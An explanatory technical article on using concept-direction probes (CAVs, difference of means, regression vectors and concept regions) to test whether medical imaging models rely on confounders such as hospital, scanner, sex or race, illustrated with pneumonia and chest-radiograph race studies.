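# Concept-direction probes for detecting reliance on confounding factors in medical imaging models

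## Confounding factors in medical images and how a network represents them

A medical imaging model is usually a neural network that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph or a close-up of a mole, and returns a score for a disease. The score may depend partly on traces of something other than the disease, such as the hospital, the scanner, or the patient's sex, age or race. One way to check for this is to gather images with and without such an attribute, find a direction in the numbers inside the network that points from the images without it to the images with it, and test whether the disease score depends on that direction. The direction is called a concept direction or, in most of the literature, a concept activation vector (CAV).

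### A pneumonia model and three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest radiographs from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on new images from both and from a third source, the Indiana University network of hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

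The measure of performance was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

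Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia because about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73% of the time. Both come from the same hospital another 25% of the time, which counts as half a correct ranking. Ranking the images by hospital alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this and obtained 0.861.

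The pooled figure of 0.931 came in good part from the network's ability to tell the hospitals apart. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than these, so the drop from the pooled figure came from losing the advantage of knowing the hospital.

To test whether prevalence was responsible, the team assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap, so the internal rise is much better established than the fall in Indiana.

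Confounding can also occur within one hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable radiographs taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department's machines came from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. They also could not say how much machines, patients and labelling each contributed to the hospital effect. Labelling was a possible cause because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

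### Confounders, mediators and correlates

Imaging papers use "confounding factor" loosely to mean anything, other than the disease itself, that leaves a trace in the image and correlates with the diagnosis in the data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change. In the pneumonia study, the hospital was the confounding factor. One shortcut was a metal token that indicated the hospital. Technicians place this token in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right.

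Some confounding factors are protected attributes, which are patient characteristics such as sex, age or race for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. People disagree about whether a diagnostic model may ever legitimately use them, partly because their association with disease can have different origins. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) names biology and bias in patient selection as two origins of the association for patient sex.

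In the stricter sense used in causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of the image's appearance and the label. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, gives an invented example. One site uses only Siemens CT scanners, and more people smoke near it, so lung nodules typical of smokers appear mostly on Siemens scans. The site is the confounder because it affects both the scan's appearance and the type of nodule, while the scanner has no effect on which nodules people develop.

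A mediator lies on the causal path between image and label. When a radiologist labels a film "enlarged heart", for example, the film determines how wide the heart appears, and that width determines the label. The width is a mediator, and a network that relies on it is doing what its developers want. The direction of causation depends on where the label comes from. According to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019), the image causes the label if editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. This is true of a radiologist's reading but not of a biopsy result. When the label comes from a biopsy, the disease produces the appearance, and any mediator lies between disease and image.

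A mere correlate has no causal link to the disease and occurs with it only because of how someone chose the images. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) deliberately created such a correlate for the task of detecting atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) by sampling chest radiographs so that a chosen share of the positive cases came from women.

Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, so the drain is an effect of the disease and fits none of the descriptions above well. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a network that detects drains might miss a pneumothorax in an emergency department, where nobody has treated the patient yet. Because hospitals everywhere insert drains, such a network could still pass a test at a new site.

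Sorting a factor into one of these kinds requires knowledge from outside the network. *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues) introduces a score that measures how strongly a variable such as age or sex influences a brain MRI model, but states that the score cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder. In the paper, a network for predicting sex from brain scans carried information about total brain volume. According to the paper, whether brain volume is a confounder or part of the explanation depends on the research question and its causal assumptions.

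### Where the factors come from

Juodelyte and colleagues also proposed the Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy (MICCAT), which classifies confounders by origin. Its main division is between patient and environmental confounders.

| Level | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Sex, age, race |
| Patient | Anatomical | Properties of the organs and the body; variations in how a disease looks |
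| Environment | External | Image tags, medical devices in the picture |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, intensity differences between machines or settings |

The split within the patient level matters for identifying what a network uses, because demographic attributes are often proxies for more physical ones. In images of skin lesions, for example, ethnicity may be a proxy for skin colour, and a developer who knows this can intervene on the colour.

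The same group tested factors from both levels by applying each to the diseased images in training and to the healthy images in testing. On CT scans with an artificial tag, the test AUC of a network pre-trained on everyday photographs fell from 0.84 to 0.02. An AUC that low means the network scored the healthy image above the diseased one in nearly every pair, because it was ranking by the tag. Smoothing the images too slightly for a human to see had a similar effect (0.7 to 0.01). Networks pre-trained on medical images were less affected, with AUCs falling to 0.22 for the tag and 0.6 for the smoothing. Real confounding factors are rarely this uniform, so these results are better evidence of what a network can pick up than of what deployed models do.

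### Layers, activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and usually applies a simple non-linear function to them. The numbers a layer produces for one image are called its activations, or its activation vector. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues shrank each radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels and added a layer of 15 units just before the output, so the network computed the disease score from only 15 numbers per image.

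It helps to treat the numbers as coordinates. Each image is then a point in a 15-dimensional activation space, and images that the network handles alike lie close together. A direction in this space is itself a list of 15 numbers, **v**. How far an image with activations **a** lies along it is the dot product

**v** · **a** = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v₁₅a₁₅.

With only two activations and the direction (0.6, 0.8), an image with activations (1, 2) has a score of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. An image with activations (2, 0) has a score of 1.2, so the first image lies further along the direction. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use this score to rank images by how likely they are to contain an artefact such as a ruler or a band-aid.

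Several units in a layer may respond to the same thing, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Pahde and colleagues therefore adopt the common assumption that a network represents a concept by a combination of units, which corresponds to a direction, rather than by a single unit. Other methods do not make this assumption and allow a concept to occupy a curved region.

A linear classifier computes **w** · **a** + b, where **w** is a list of weights, **a** is the list of activations and b is a constant, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. The boundary between "yes" and "no" is flat (a straight line if there are two activations), and **w** is perpendicular to it. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on the activations without changing the network. If a linear probe is trained to separate Mount Sinai images from NIH images, its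 **w** is a candidate for the concept direction "Mount Sinai", although there are other ways to fit a concept direction.

Work from 2018 already showed that such a direction can dominate the space. Zech and colleagues looked for the directions along which their images' activations varied most, and found that the hospital accounted for more of that variation than pneumonia did.

### Why a heatmap often misses the cue

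The more familiar way to inspect an imaging model is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each part of the image by its estimated influence on the output. Heatmaps work best for cues with a specific location in the image. Pahde and colleagues distinguish localised objects, such as band-aids and rulers, from artefacts without a location, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners. A brightness shift affects the whole image, including the lungs, so if a pneumonia model's heatmap highlights the lungs, a viewer cannot tell whether the model responded to the infiltrate there or to the scanner's brightness.

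The hospital study shows that such traces can spread across most of an image. The researchers divided each NIH radiograph into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of those regions were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

A patient's sex seems to behave similarly in chest radiographs. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may carry part of the signal, but that the network may be using something else. Their work is also the best case for keeping heatmaps, because it shows that averaged heatmaps can give evidence of reliance on sex. They trained a model on radiographs in which nearly all the women and almost none of the men had fluid around the lungs. Then they ranked image regions by average importance over many heatmaps and compared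 the ranking with that of a model trained to predict sex. The two rankings agreed closely even after controlling for the ranking from a reference model trained on balanced data (a partial correlation of about 0.9 for one architecture), and the agreement weakened as they balanced the training data. The method requires two extra models and roughly aligned images, and it does not show what the model responds to in the marked regions.

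Individual heatmaps may not reflect what the network has learned. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) tested eight saliency methods in several ways, and every method failed at least one test. On one of the two datasets, five of the eight were insensitive to randomising the network's parameters, even though this should destroy whatever the map explains.

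A network may also process localized cues and diffuse cues in different layers. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 linear probes along the image encoder of MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on chest radiographs and medical text, and trained each probe to predict a disease. For pneumothorax, the probes' confidence on images with and without drains diverged only in the late layers. In a second dataset, with two makes of scanner, confidence jumped early, as one would expect of a diffuse cue. This result is weak because one scanner make contributed only four positive test cases and its images also carried a visible "R" marker. In the drain data, three of five images that the team inspected were labelled as having no drain when they had one.

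### From a direction to a verdict

Concept directions are appealing for cues like these mainly because they do not require the cue to have a location in the image. But finding a direction for "hospital" is not enough to conclude that a model wrongly relies on the hospital. That conclusion depends on several further questions, and each must be answered separately.

A probe could almost certainly read the hospital from the model's activations in the 2018 study, but a model's output need not depend on an attribute that a probe can read. Achara and colleagues could read sex about equally well from their heavily biased model and from its balanced counterpart (AUC 0.92 and 0.91). The probe's direction may also be misnamed. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and those at NIH 47, so a direction that separates the two hospitals will probably separate older from younger patients as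 well, and "hospital" may be the wrong word for what it captures. Even if the name is right and the output does respond, the dependence may not be a fault, since the model might have found something that a doctor would also take into account. The finding also may not hold in hospitals and patient groups that contributed no images to the model or to the probe.

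## How a concept direction is computed

Most methods for computing a concept direction follow or modify the one that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user defines the concept by supplying example images. The method works on a trained network without retraining it, even if the network was never trained on labels for that concept.

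### The procedure

1. Choose a layer. This divides the network into a first part f, which turns an image x into m activations **a** = f(x), and a second part h, which turns those activations into the score for a class such as pneumonia.
2. Collect a probe set, which consists of positive images that show the attribute and negative images for comparison.
3. Run every image through f and record its activations.
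4. Train a linear classifier, with weights **w** and a constant b, to separate the activations of the positive images from those of the negative ones.
5. Take the normal (the perpendicular) of the classifier's boundary, which is **w**, and divide it by its length to get the concept direction **v** = **w** / ‖**w**‖.

The probe images do not have to come from the network's training data. Kim and colleagues used random images as negatives, and in some experiments they used only 30 images from a search engine. They also trained classifiers to separate two named concepts, instead of separating one concept from random images. This suits attributes such as sex or scanner make, where the natural comparison is between women and men or between one manufacturer and another.

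The classifier rarely separates the two groups completely. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that it typically classifies 80–95% of the images correctly. The procedure also returns a direction for any images the user supplies, and Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen "concept" set will produce one.

To use the direction, we add a very small multiple ε of **v** to an image's activations and see how fast the class score changes. This rate is the directional derivative:

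lim (ε → 0) [h(**a** + ε**v**) − h(**a**)] / ε = ∇h(**a**) · **v**.

The gradient ∇h(**a**) gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. The method is best known for the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which the directional derivative along **v** is positive. Any conclusion drawn from the TCAV score depends on **v** pointing in the direction of the concept.

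### Classifiers, means and patterns

The original software fits a linear support vector machine by default, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note. With labels y of +1 and −1, a support vector machine minimises the sum over all images of

max(0, 1 − y(**w** · **a** + b)),

plus a penalty λ‖**w**‖² that keeps the weights small. An image that lies well on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to the sum, so the images near the boundary determine the direction. Logistic regression, the other common choice, models the probability of the attribute as 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **a** + b)) and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with the same kind of penalty.

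A simpler method involves no classifier. It takes the average activations of the positive images and subtracts the average activations of the negative ones:

**v** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also describes a variant called FastCAV, which subtracts the average of all the images instead. That average lies on the line between the two group averages, so FastCAV gives a shorter vector in the same direction.

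Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrive at the difference of means by another route. A classifier predicts the attribute t from the activations. They reverse this and ask how the activations depend on the attribute, fitting each activation separately as a straight-line function of t. The slopes form the vector

**v** = Cov(**a**, t) / Var(t),

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. They call this a pattern, and they call a classifier's weights a filter. Suppose t is 1 for a share p of the images and 0 for the rest. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(**μ**₊ − **μ**₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so the pattern equals the difference of means. Coding the labels as +1 and −1 halves the vector's length and leaves its direction unchanged.

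The distinction between filters and patterns comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues examined it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014).

### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations,

a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n,

where t is 1 for images with the attribute and 0 for images without it, and n is noise independent of t. "Noise" here means anything unrelated to the attribute, which could include the patient's build or the exposure of the film. Changing the attribute moves a₁ by 1 and does not move a₂, so the true direction is (1, 0).

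A classifier's weights can differ from the direction in which an attribute changes the activations, because the classifier also has to cancel noise. Suppose a₁ = t + n and a₂ = n, where t is 1 for images with the attribute and 0 for images without it, and n is noise. The attribute changes only a₁, so its true direction is (1, 0). An image with the attribute and n = 2 has activations (3, 2), while an image without it and n = 4 has activations (4, 4), so a₁ alone ranks the second image higher. Subtracting a₂ from a₁ removes the noise and gives the two images scores of 1 and 0. The best separating weights are therefore (1, −1), or (1, −1)/√2 at length one, which is 45 degrees away from the true direction. The second weight only cancels noise and does not indicate that the attribute affects a₂. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) identifies this noise cancellation as the main reason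 a linear model's weights fail to match the signal.

Now take two possible outputs for the rest of the network.

| Output | Change when t goes from 0 to 1 | Derivative along (1, −1)/√2 | Derivative along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| a₁ + a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the model's output is a₂, its gradient is (0, 1), and the dot product with the classifier's direction is −0.71. An investigator would conclude that the attribute lowers the disease score, although changing the attribute has no effect on the score. If the output is a₁ + a₂, the gradient is (1, 1) and the dot product is zero, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that the model does not rely on the attribute. In a large probe set, the difference of means is (1, 0), which gives the right answer in both cases.

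*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses nearly the same example to explain why raw regression weights would be misleading in a study of brain connections. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the standard correction to recordings of brain activity, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data and dividing by the variance of the target. In our example, this turns (1, −1) back into (1, 0).

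The penalty on the weights also affects the direction. If we fit the example by least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights (scaled per image), the direction is proportional to (σ² + λ, −σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. As λ increases from near zero, the direction moves from the misleading (1, −1) toward (1, 0). Many users leave the penalty at its default, so the default can determine how far the direction is from the true one.

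The difference of means is correct in this example only if the noise n is unrelated to the attribute. If n is 0.5 higher on average in the positive images, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which wrongly indicates reliance when the output is a₂. The classifier's weights do not change, since a₁ − a₂ still equals t. A difference of means for "hospital" in the pneumonia data would similarly pick up the age gap between the two hospitals. Choosing positive and negative images from patients of similar ages would remove much of this effect.

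### Which direction is closer in real networks

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on networks for which they could work out the correct direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand radiographs in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also used a synthetic dataset of cartoon birds. Because they could produce the same image with and without the artefact, they could compare each fitted direction with the shift the artefact caused in the activations.

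In all 13 convolutional layers of one network (VGG16), and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true shift than the support vector machine's direction was. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the artefact from images without it. This is the same trade-off as in the two-activation example, and it means that a probe's high AUC does not show that its weights point in the right direction. The result is partly due to the test's design, because the test rewards closeness to the average shift, which the difference of means estimates. But an investigator who asks what would happen if the artefact were absent wants to know that shift. A more serious limitation is that there is no comparable check for the attributes that matter most, such as the hospital or the patient's sex, because nobody can add them to a radiograph as cleanly as a timestamp.

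Differences in scale between activations explain some of the gap. If one activation takes values a thousand times larger than the others, the attribute's shift along it is also a thousand times larger, but a classifier needs a weight only a thousandth as large to use it. The weights therefore point in a different direction from the shift. Rescaling the activations before fitting brought the support vector machine's directions closer to the true ones, although the pattern still did better. Pahde and colleagues note that users often skip this step.

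Wenkmann and Garreau report that different methods gave very similar directions in their experiments. This finding and the one above can both hold, because the methods agree when the noise is about equally large in every direction or when the penalty is strong, and they diverge when several activations share the same noise, as a₁ and a₂ do. An investigator can compute both directions for the network being studied and measure the angle between them. If the angle is large, any conclusion about reliance may depend on the choice of method.

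*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares many estimators, and its results are also evidence against judging a direction only by how well it separates concepts. The linear support vector machine separated concepts especially well, but removing its direction from the activations still affected performance on images without the concept.

### Attributes that vary by degree

Age is a continuous variable, so a classifier can use it only if patients are split into groups. Comparing patients over 70 with patients under 40, for example, discards everyone in between. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the classifier with a regression. For images with a measured value c and activations **a**, the regression finds the vector **v** that minimises the sum of (c − **v** · **a**)², so that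 **v** points towards activations typical of larger values of c.

They trained a network to recognise tumour tissue in lymph-node samples from breast cancer patients, then took 300 image patches from another dataset in which annotators had outlined every nucleus. From the outlines, they computed the average area, shape and texture of the nuclei in each patch, and used regression to fit a vector for each measure. They judged the fit by R², the share of the variation in the measure that the regression explains. The network represented most measures in its early layers. For the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, R² was close to zero on average and varied greatly between runs. They suggest that the vectors fitted for it may be random directions.

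The same regression would work for age, but it has the same problem as the classifier. If t in the example above is a patient's age instead of a yes-or-no label, a₁ − a₂ still equals t exactly, so least squares again returns (1, −1). *Navigating Neural Space* focuses on binary labels, but its formula Cov(**a**, t) / Var(t) also applies to continuous ones and again gives (1, 0). Each entry is then the average change in one activation per year of age. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* makes a similar correction after predicting age from brain connections, interpreting each connection's covariance with the predicted age instead of its raw weight. An average change per year can mislead if an activation changes only in old age, or rises and then falls.

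### Layer and position

The right layer for computing a direction depends on the attribute. Networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and objects such as band-aids in later ones, so a slight colour shift from a scanner may be easiest to find early. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing directions in several layers, because directions from different layers cannot be equivalent in general. They call two directions consistent if a step along the first, passed through the intervening layers, always produces the step along the second. Many networks replace negative values with zero between layers, which prevents consistency because the same early step then has different later effects in different images. For example, adding 1 to a value of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to −3 leaves the result at zero.

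A layer in a convolutional network computes a set of features, called channels, at every point of a coarse grid laid over the image. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list, so a 7-by-7 grid with 512 channels gives 25,088 activations. Averaging each channel over the grid, which is called pooling, gives 512 activations.

Flattening allows the direction to depend on location. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with synthetic images of striped and plain shapes. When the stripes in the positive images were always on one side, the direction could come to represent stripes on that side rather than stripes in general. Similarly, a direction fitted on radiographs with a marker in the upper left corner may miss the same marker in the upper right. A pooled direction would respond to both, but it could also respond to something similar elsewhere in the image. Pooling loses little when the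 concept is a brightness shift across the whole film.

Flattening also makes separation too easy. If there are more activations than images, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, however the investigator labels them. For example, it can nearly always separate sixty radiographs with 25,088 activations each into "men" and "women", even if the investigator assigns the labels by tossing a coin. Infinitely many boundaries then fit perfectly, and the penalty and the software's settings determine which one the user gets.

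### The negative images

A concept direction describes a difference between two groups, so it depends on the negative images as much as the positive ones. Randomly chosen negatives may include some images that have the attribute, but this alone does limited harm. If a share q of the negatives have the attribute, and the negatives otherwise resemble the rest of the probe set, the difference of means is multiplied by 1 − q but keeps its direction.

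The greater danger is that the groups differ in some other way. For example, a direction for chest drains might use radiographs of patients with a drain as positives and random radiographs as negatives. Nearly all the positives come from patients treated for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or for fluid around the lung, and most of the negatives do not. The direction will then point partly towards the disease, and a pneumothorax model will appear to rely on drains even if it doesn't. Using patients with an untreated pneumothorax as negatives would be a fairer comparison. Nicolson and colleagues found in a melanoma task that the choice of negatives can substantially change what a direction means.

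Someone can also tamper with the probe images. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small, deliberate changes to the positive images can move the fitted direction enough to make an irrelevant concept seem important or an important one seem irrelevant, without any change to the model under test. A regulator or hospital that checks a vendor's model this way should therefore not rely on probe images that the vendor supplies.

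### How many images are enough

Another random sample of negative images would give a slightly different direction. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this variability by adding up the variances of all the vector's entries. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a fixed set of positive images and a growing number N of random negatives. They assumed that the fitted weights **w**_N settle on a limit **w**_∞ as N grows, and proved that in this case

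√N (**w**_N − **w**_∞)

approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many negatives cut it to a tenth. The proof also requires some milder conditions, such as that the random images surround the average positive image on all sides in activation space.

Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 directions at each setting, using between 10 and 300 negatives, on networks for images, text, tables, and images combined with text. In all of these experiments, the variance of the direction fell approximately as 1/N. The choice of layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty changed the size of the variance but not this pattern. Difference of means gave the least variable directions for a given amount of computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using it with as many negatives as resources allow to get a stable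 direction. The variance of the TCAV score, however, may stop falling even as the direction becomes more stable.

For medical images, the fixed set of positives is an important restriction, because images with the attribute are often the scarce ones. If both groups are random samples, the variance of the difference of means is

S₊/n₊ + S₋/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative images, and S₊ and S₋ measure how widely each group is spread. Suppose the spreads are equal and there are 50 images in each group. Increasing the negatives from 50 to 5,000 then only about halves the variance, because the 50 positives still contribute their full share. Zaigrajew and colleagues used 500 images in each group where the data allowed, a number they chose after checking when the directions became stable.

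Adding images also does not correct a direction that is wrong for other reasons. In the two-activation example, the classifier still converges to (1, −1)/√2 as the probe set grows.

### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that images with the attribute lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that there is no particular reason to expect a network's activations to be arranged this way. For example, tigers, lions, zebras and cows could lie at the four corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. Something similar could happen in medicine if two hospitals' portable scanners left quite different traces, because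 the activations for portable images might then form two separate clusters.

Their alternative is a concept activation region, which can have curved boundaries and several parts. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two sets of activations are. Roughly, a point belongs to the region if it is closer on average to the positive images than to the negative ones. In practice, a support vector machine with a kernel computes the boundary. In their experiments, these regions captured where concepts lie in activation space substantially more accurately than flat boundaries did. The advantage may depend on the layer, since Zaigrajew and colleagues found that some linear methods separated concepts as well as non-linear probes did in the final representations of three large vision networks.

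A region has no single direction in which to take a step, so Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the region. Unlike the TCAV score, this share is calculated without using the network's score for the class. In the pooled pneumonia data, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, so about 91% of them would fall inside an accurate "Mount Sinai" region, even if the network's pneumonia score did not depend on the hospital.

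## What it shows that an attribute can be read from a model

There is strong evidence that probes can predict patients' race well above chance from the activations of a network that detects disease in chest radiographs. People often cite this result as a reason to suspect the network of bias. That suspicion rests on two further claims, that the network learned to recognise race while learning to detect disease and that it uses race when it scores a radiograph, and each claim needs its own evidence.

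### Race in chest radiographs

Radiologists generally cannot tell a patient's race from a chest radiograph, but neural networks can. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) assembled about 680,000 radiographs of 209,000 patients from MIMIC-CXR, collected at a Boston hospital, CheXpert, collected at Stanford, and a third collection from Emory University. They trained a network on each collection to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC for telling one group from the others was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from the other two.

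The team could not determine what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, disease labels alone reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Among MIMIC-CXR images with no abnormal finding, race was about as easy to predict as in the whole collection (0.91 to 0.95). Networks still did well after a filter had removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. However, the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the team trained a network on images with an equal distribution of disease across groups. Balancing usually means discarding images, which might explain part of the drop.

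These networks were trained on race labels, so they show that radiographs contain traces of race, but not what a disease model does with those traces. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, tested this more directly. The team trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR images, removed its last layer and froze the rest. They then trained a new last layer to predict race from the activations that the disease layer had used. It reached an AUC of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients.

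Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The 2022 paper makes a similar claim, that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. It bases that claim on its own results and earlier reports of unequal performance, and notes that it did not establish any new disparities.

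### Networks that never learned race

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on the same CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR patients and named it SPLIT ("supervised prediction layer information test"). Their disease networks detected 14 conditions and had 1,024 activations in the layer before the output.

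They also ran the test on three networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race. One was trained to detect disease in White patients only, another was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and the third had random weights and no training. The table gives the AUC for telling each racial group from the others. For the last row, they trained a whole network to predict race, instead of only a new last layer.

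| What the network had trained on | CheXpert: White | Asian | Black | MIMIC-CXR: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
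| Race | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On CheXpert, the network trained on everyday photographs predicted race practically as well as the disease network. It had never processed a radiograph, so it cannot have learned to recognise race in one. Its features are general enough that a new last layer can combine them to predict race. Even a network with random weights preserves part of the signal.

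The disease networks started from the ImageNet weights, so the second and fourth rows show roughly what training for disease added. On CheXpert, this training changed the AUC by at most 0.01. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUC rose by 0.03 for White and Black patients and fell by 0.02 for Asian patients. The network trained only on White patients shows most of the same rise, although its training data included no other group for comparison, so the rise probably comes from features that suit radiographs better in general.

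The results for sex were similar. On CheXpert, sex could be read with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.95 from the disease network and 0.91 to 0.93 from the ImageNet network. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that age, race and sex can also be read from disease models for eye and skin images. Without a similar comparison to an ImageNet network, such results do not show that the models learned these attributes from their training for disease.

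If "encoded" means only that a probe can predict the attribute, the ImageNet network encodes race in chest radiographs too. Glocker and colleagues seem to use the word more strictly, to mean something the network learned. This difference explains some of the disagreement over what these tests show.

The comparison weakens the claim that the disease network learned to encode race, but it does not show that the network does not use race. The layer that predicts disease can still use features that existed before disease training.

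### Readable but unused

The test cannot show whether the disease score uses race. The last layer of the disease network computes the score **w**_d · **a** + b from the activations **a**. SPLIT discards the disease weights **w**_d and fits new weights **w**_r that predict race. The probe's AUC would therefore be the same whether **w**_d used no information about race or used only that information.

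Glocker and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with points that differ in colour and shape and have two features each. In their scenario A, one feature gives the colour and the other the shape. A network that has learned only colour needs only the colour feature, so a probe for shape fails.

In scenario B, both tasks need both features but combine them differently. Suppose a₁ + a₂ gives the colour and a₁ − a₂ gives the shape. A probe can then read shape perfectly from a network that has learned only colour. But raising a₁ by 1 and lowering a₂ by 1 changes the shape score by 2 and leaves the colour score unchanged, so the network's output does not depend on shape.

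In scenario C, colour and shape nearly always occur together, so the weights that predict one also predict the other. A model trained to predict colour may therefore be using shape.

A successful probe rules out scenario A but cannot distinguish B from C, however high its AUC. For this reason, Glocker and colleagues call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses an attribute. They compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. For example, Achara and colleagues could read sex about equally well from their biased and balanced models.

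### Testing whether race and disease share a direction

To find out which scenario applied to chest radiographs, Glocker and colleagues trained a multitask network with one shared set of layers and separate last layers for disease, sex and race. They reasoned that if race were closely tied to the prediction of disease, the features for the two tasks should point in similar directions in activation space.

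The multitask network predicted race with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.96 on CheXpert, but it detected disease no better than the disease-only network. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, both had an AUC of about 0.86 or 0.87. This suggests that race labels added nothing useful for detecting disease. A probe read race from the disease-only network with an AUC about 0.17 lower on average than from the multitask network, which shows that the disease-only network carried less information about race. Glocker and colleagues use this result to argue against the possibility that the disease-only network already had all the information about race that it could use. The result does not exclude a small effect on the disease score, for which a weak signal might be enough.

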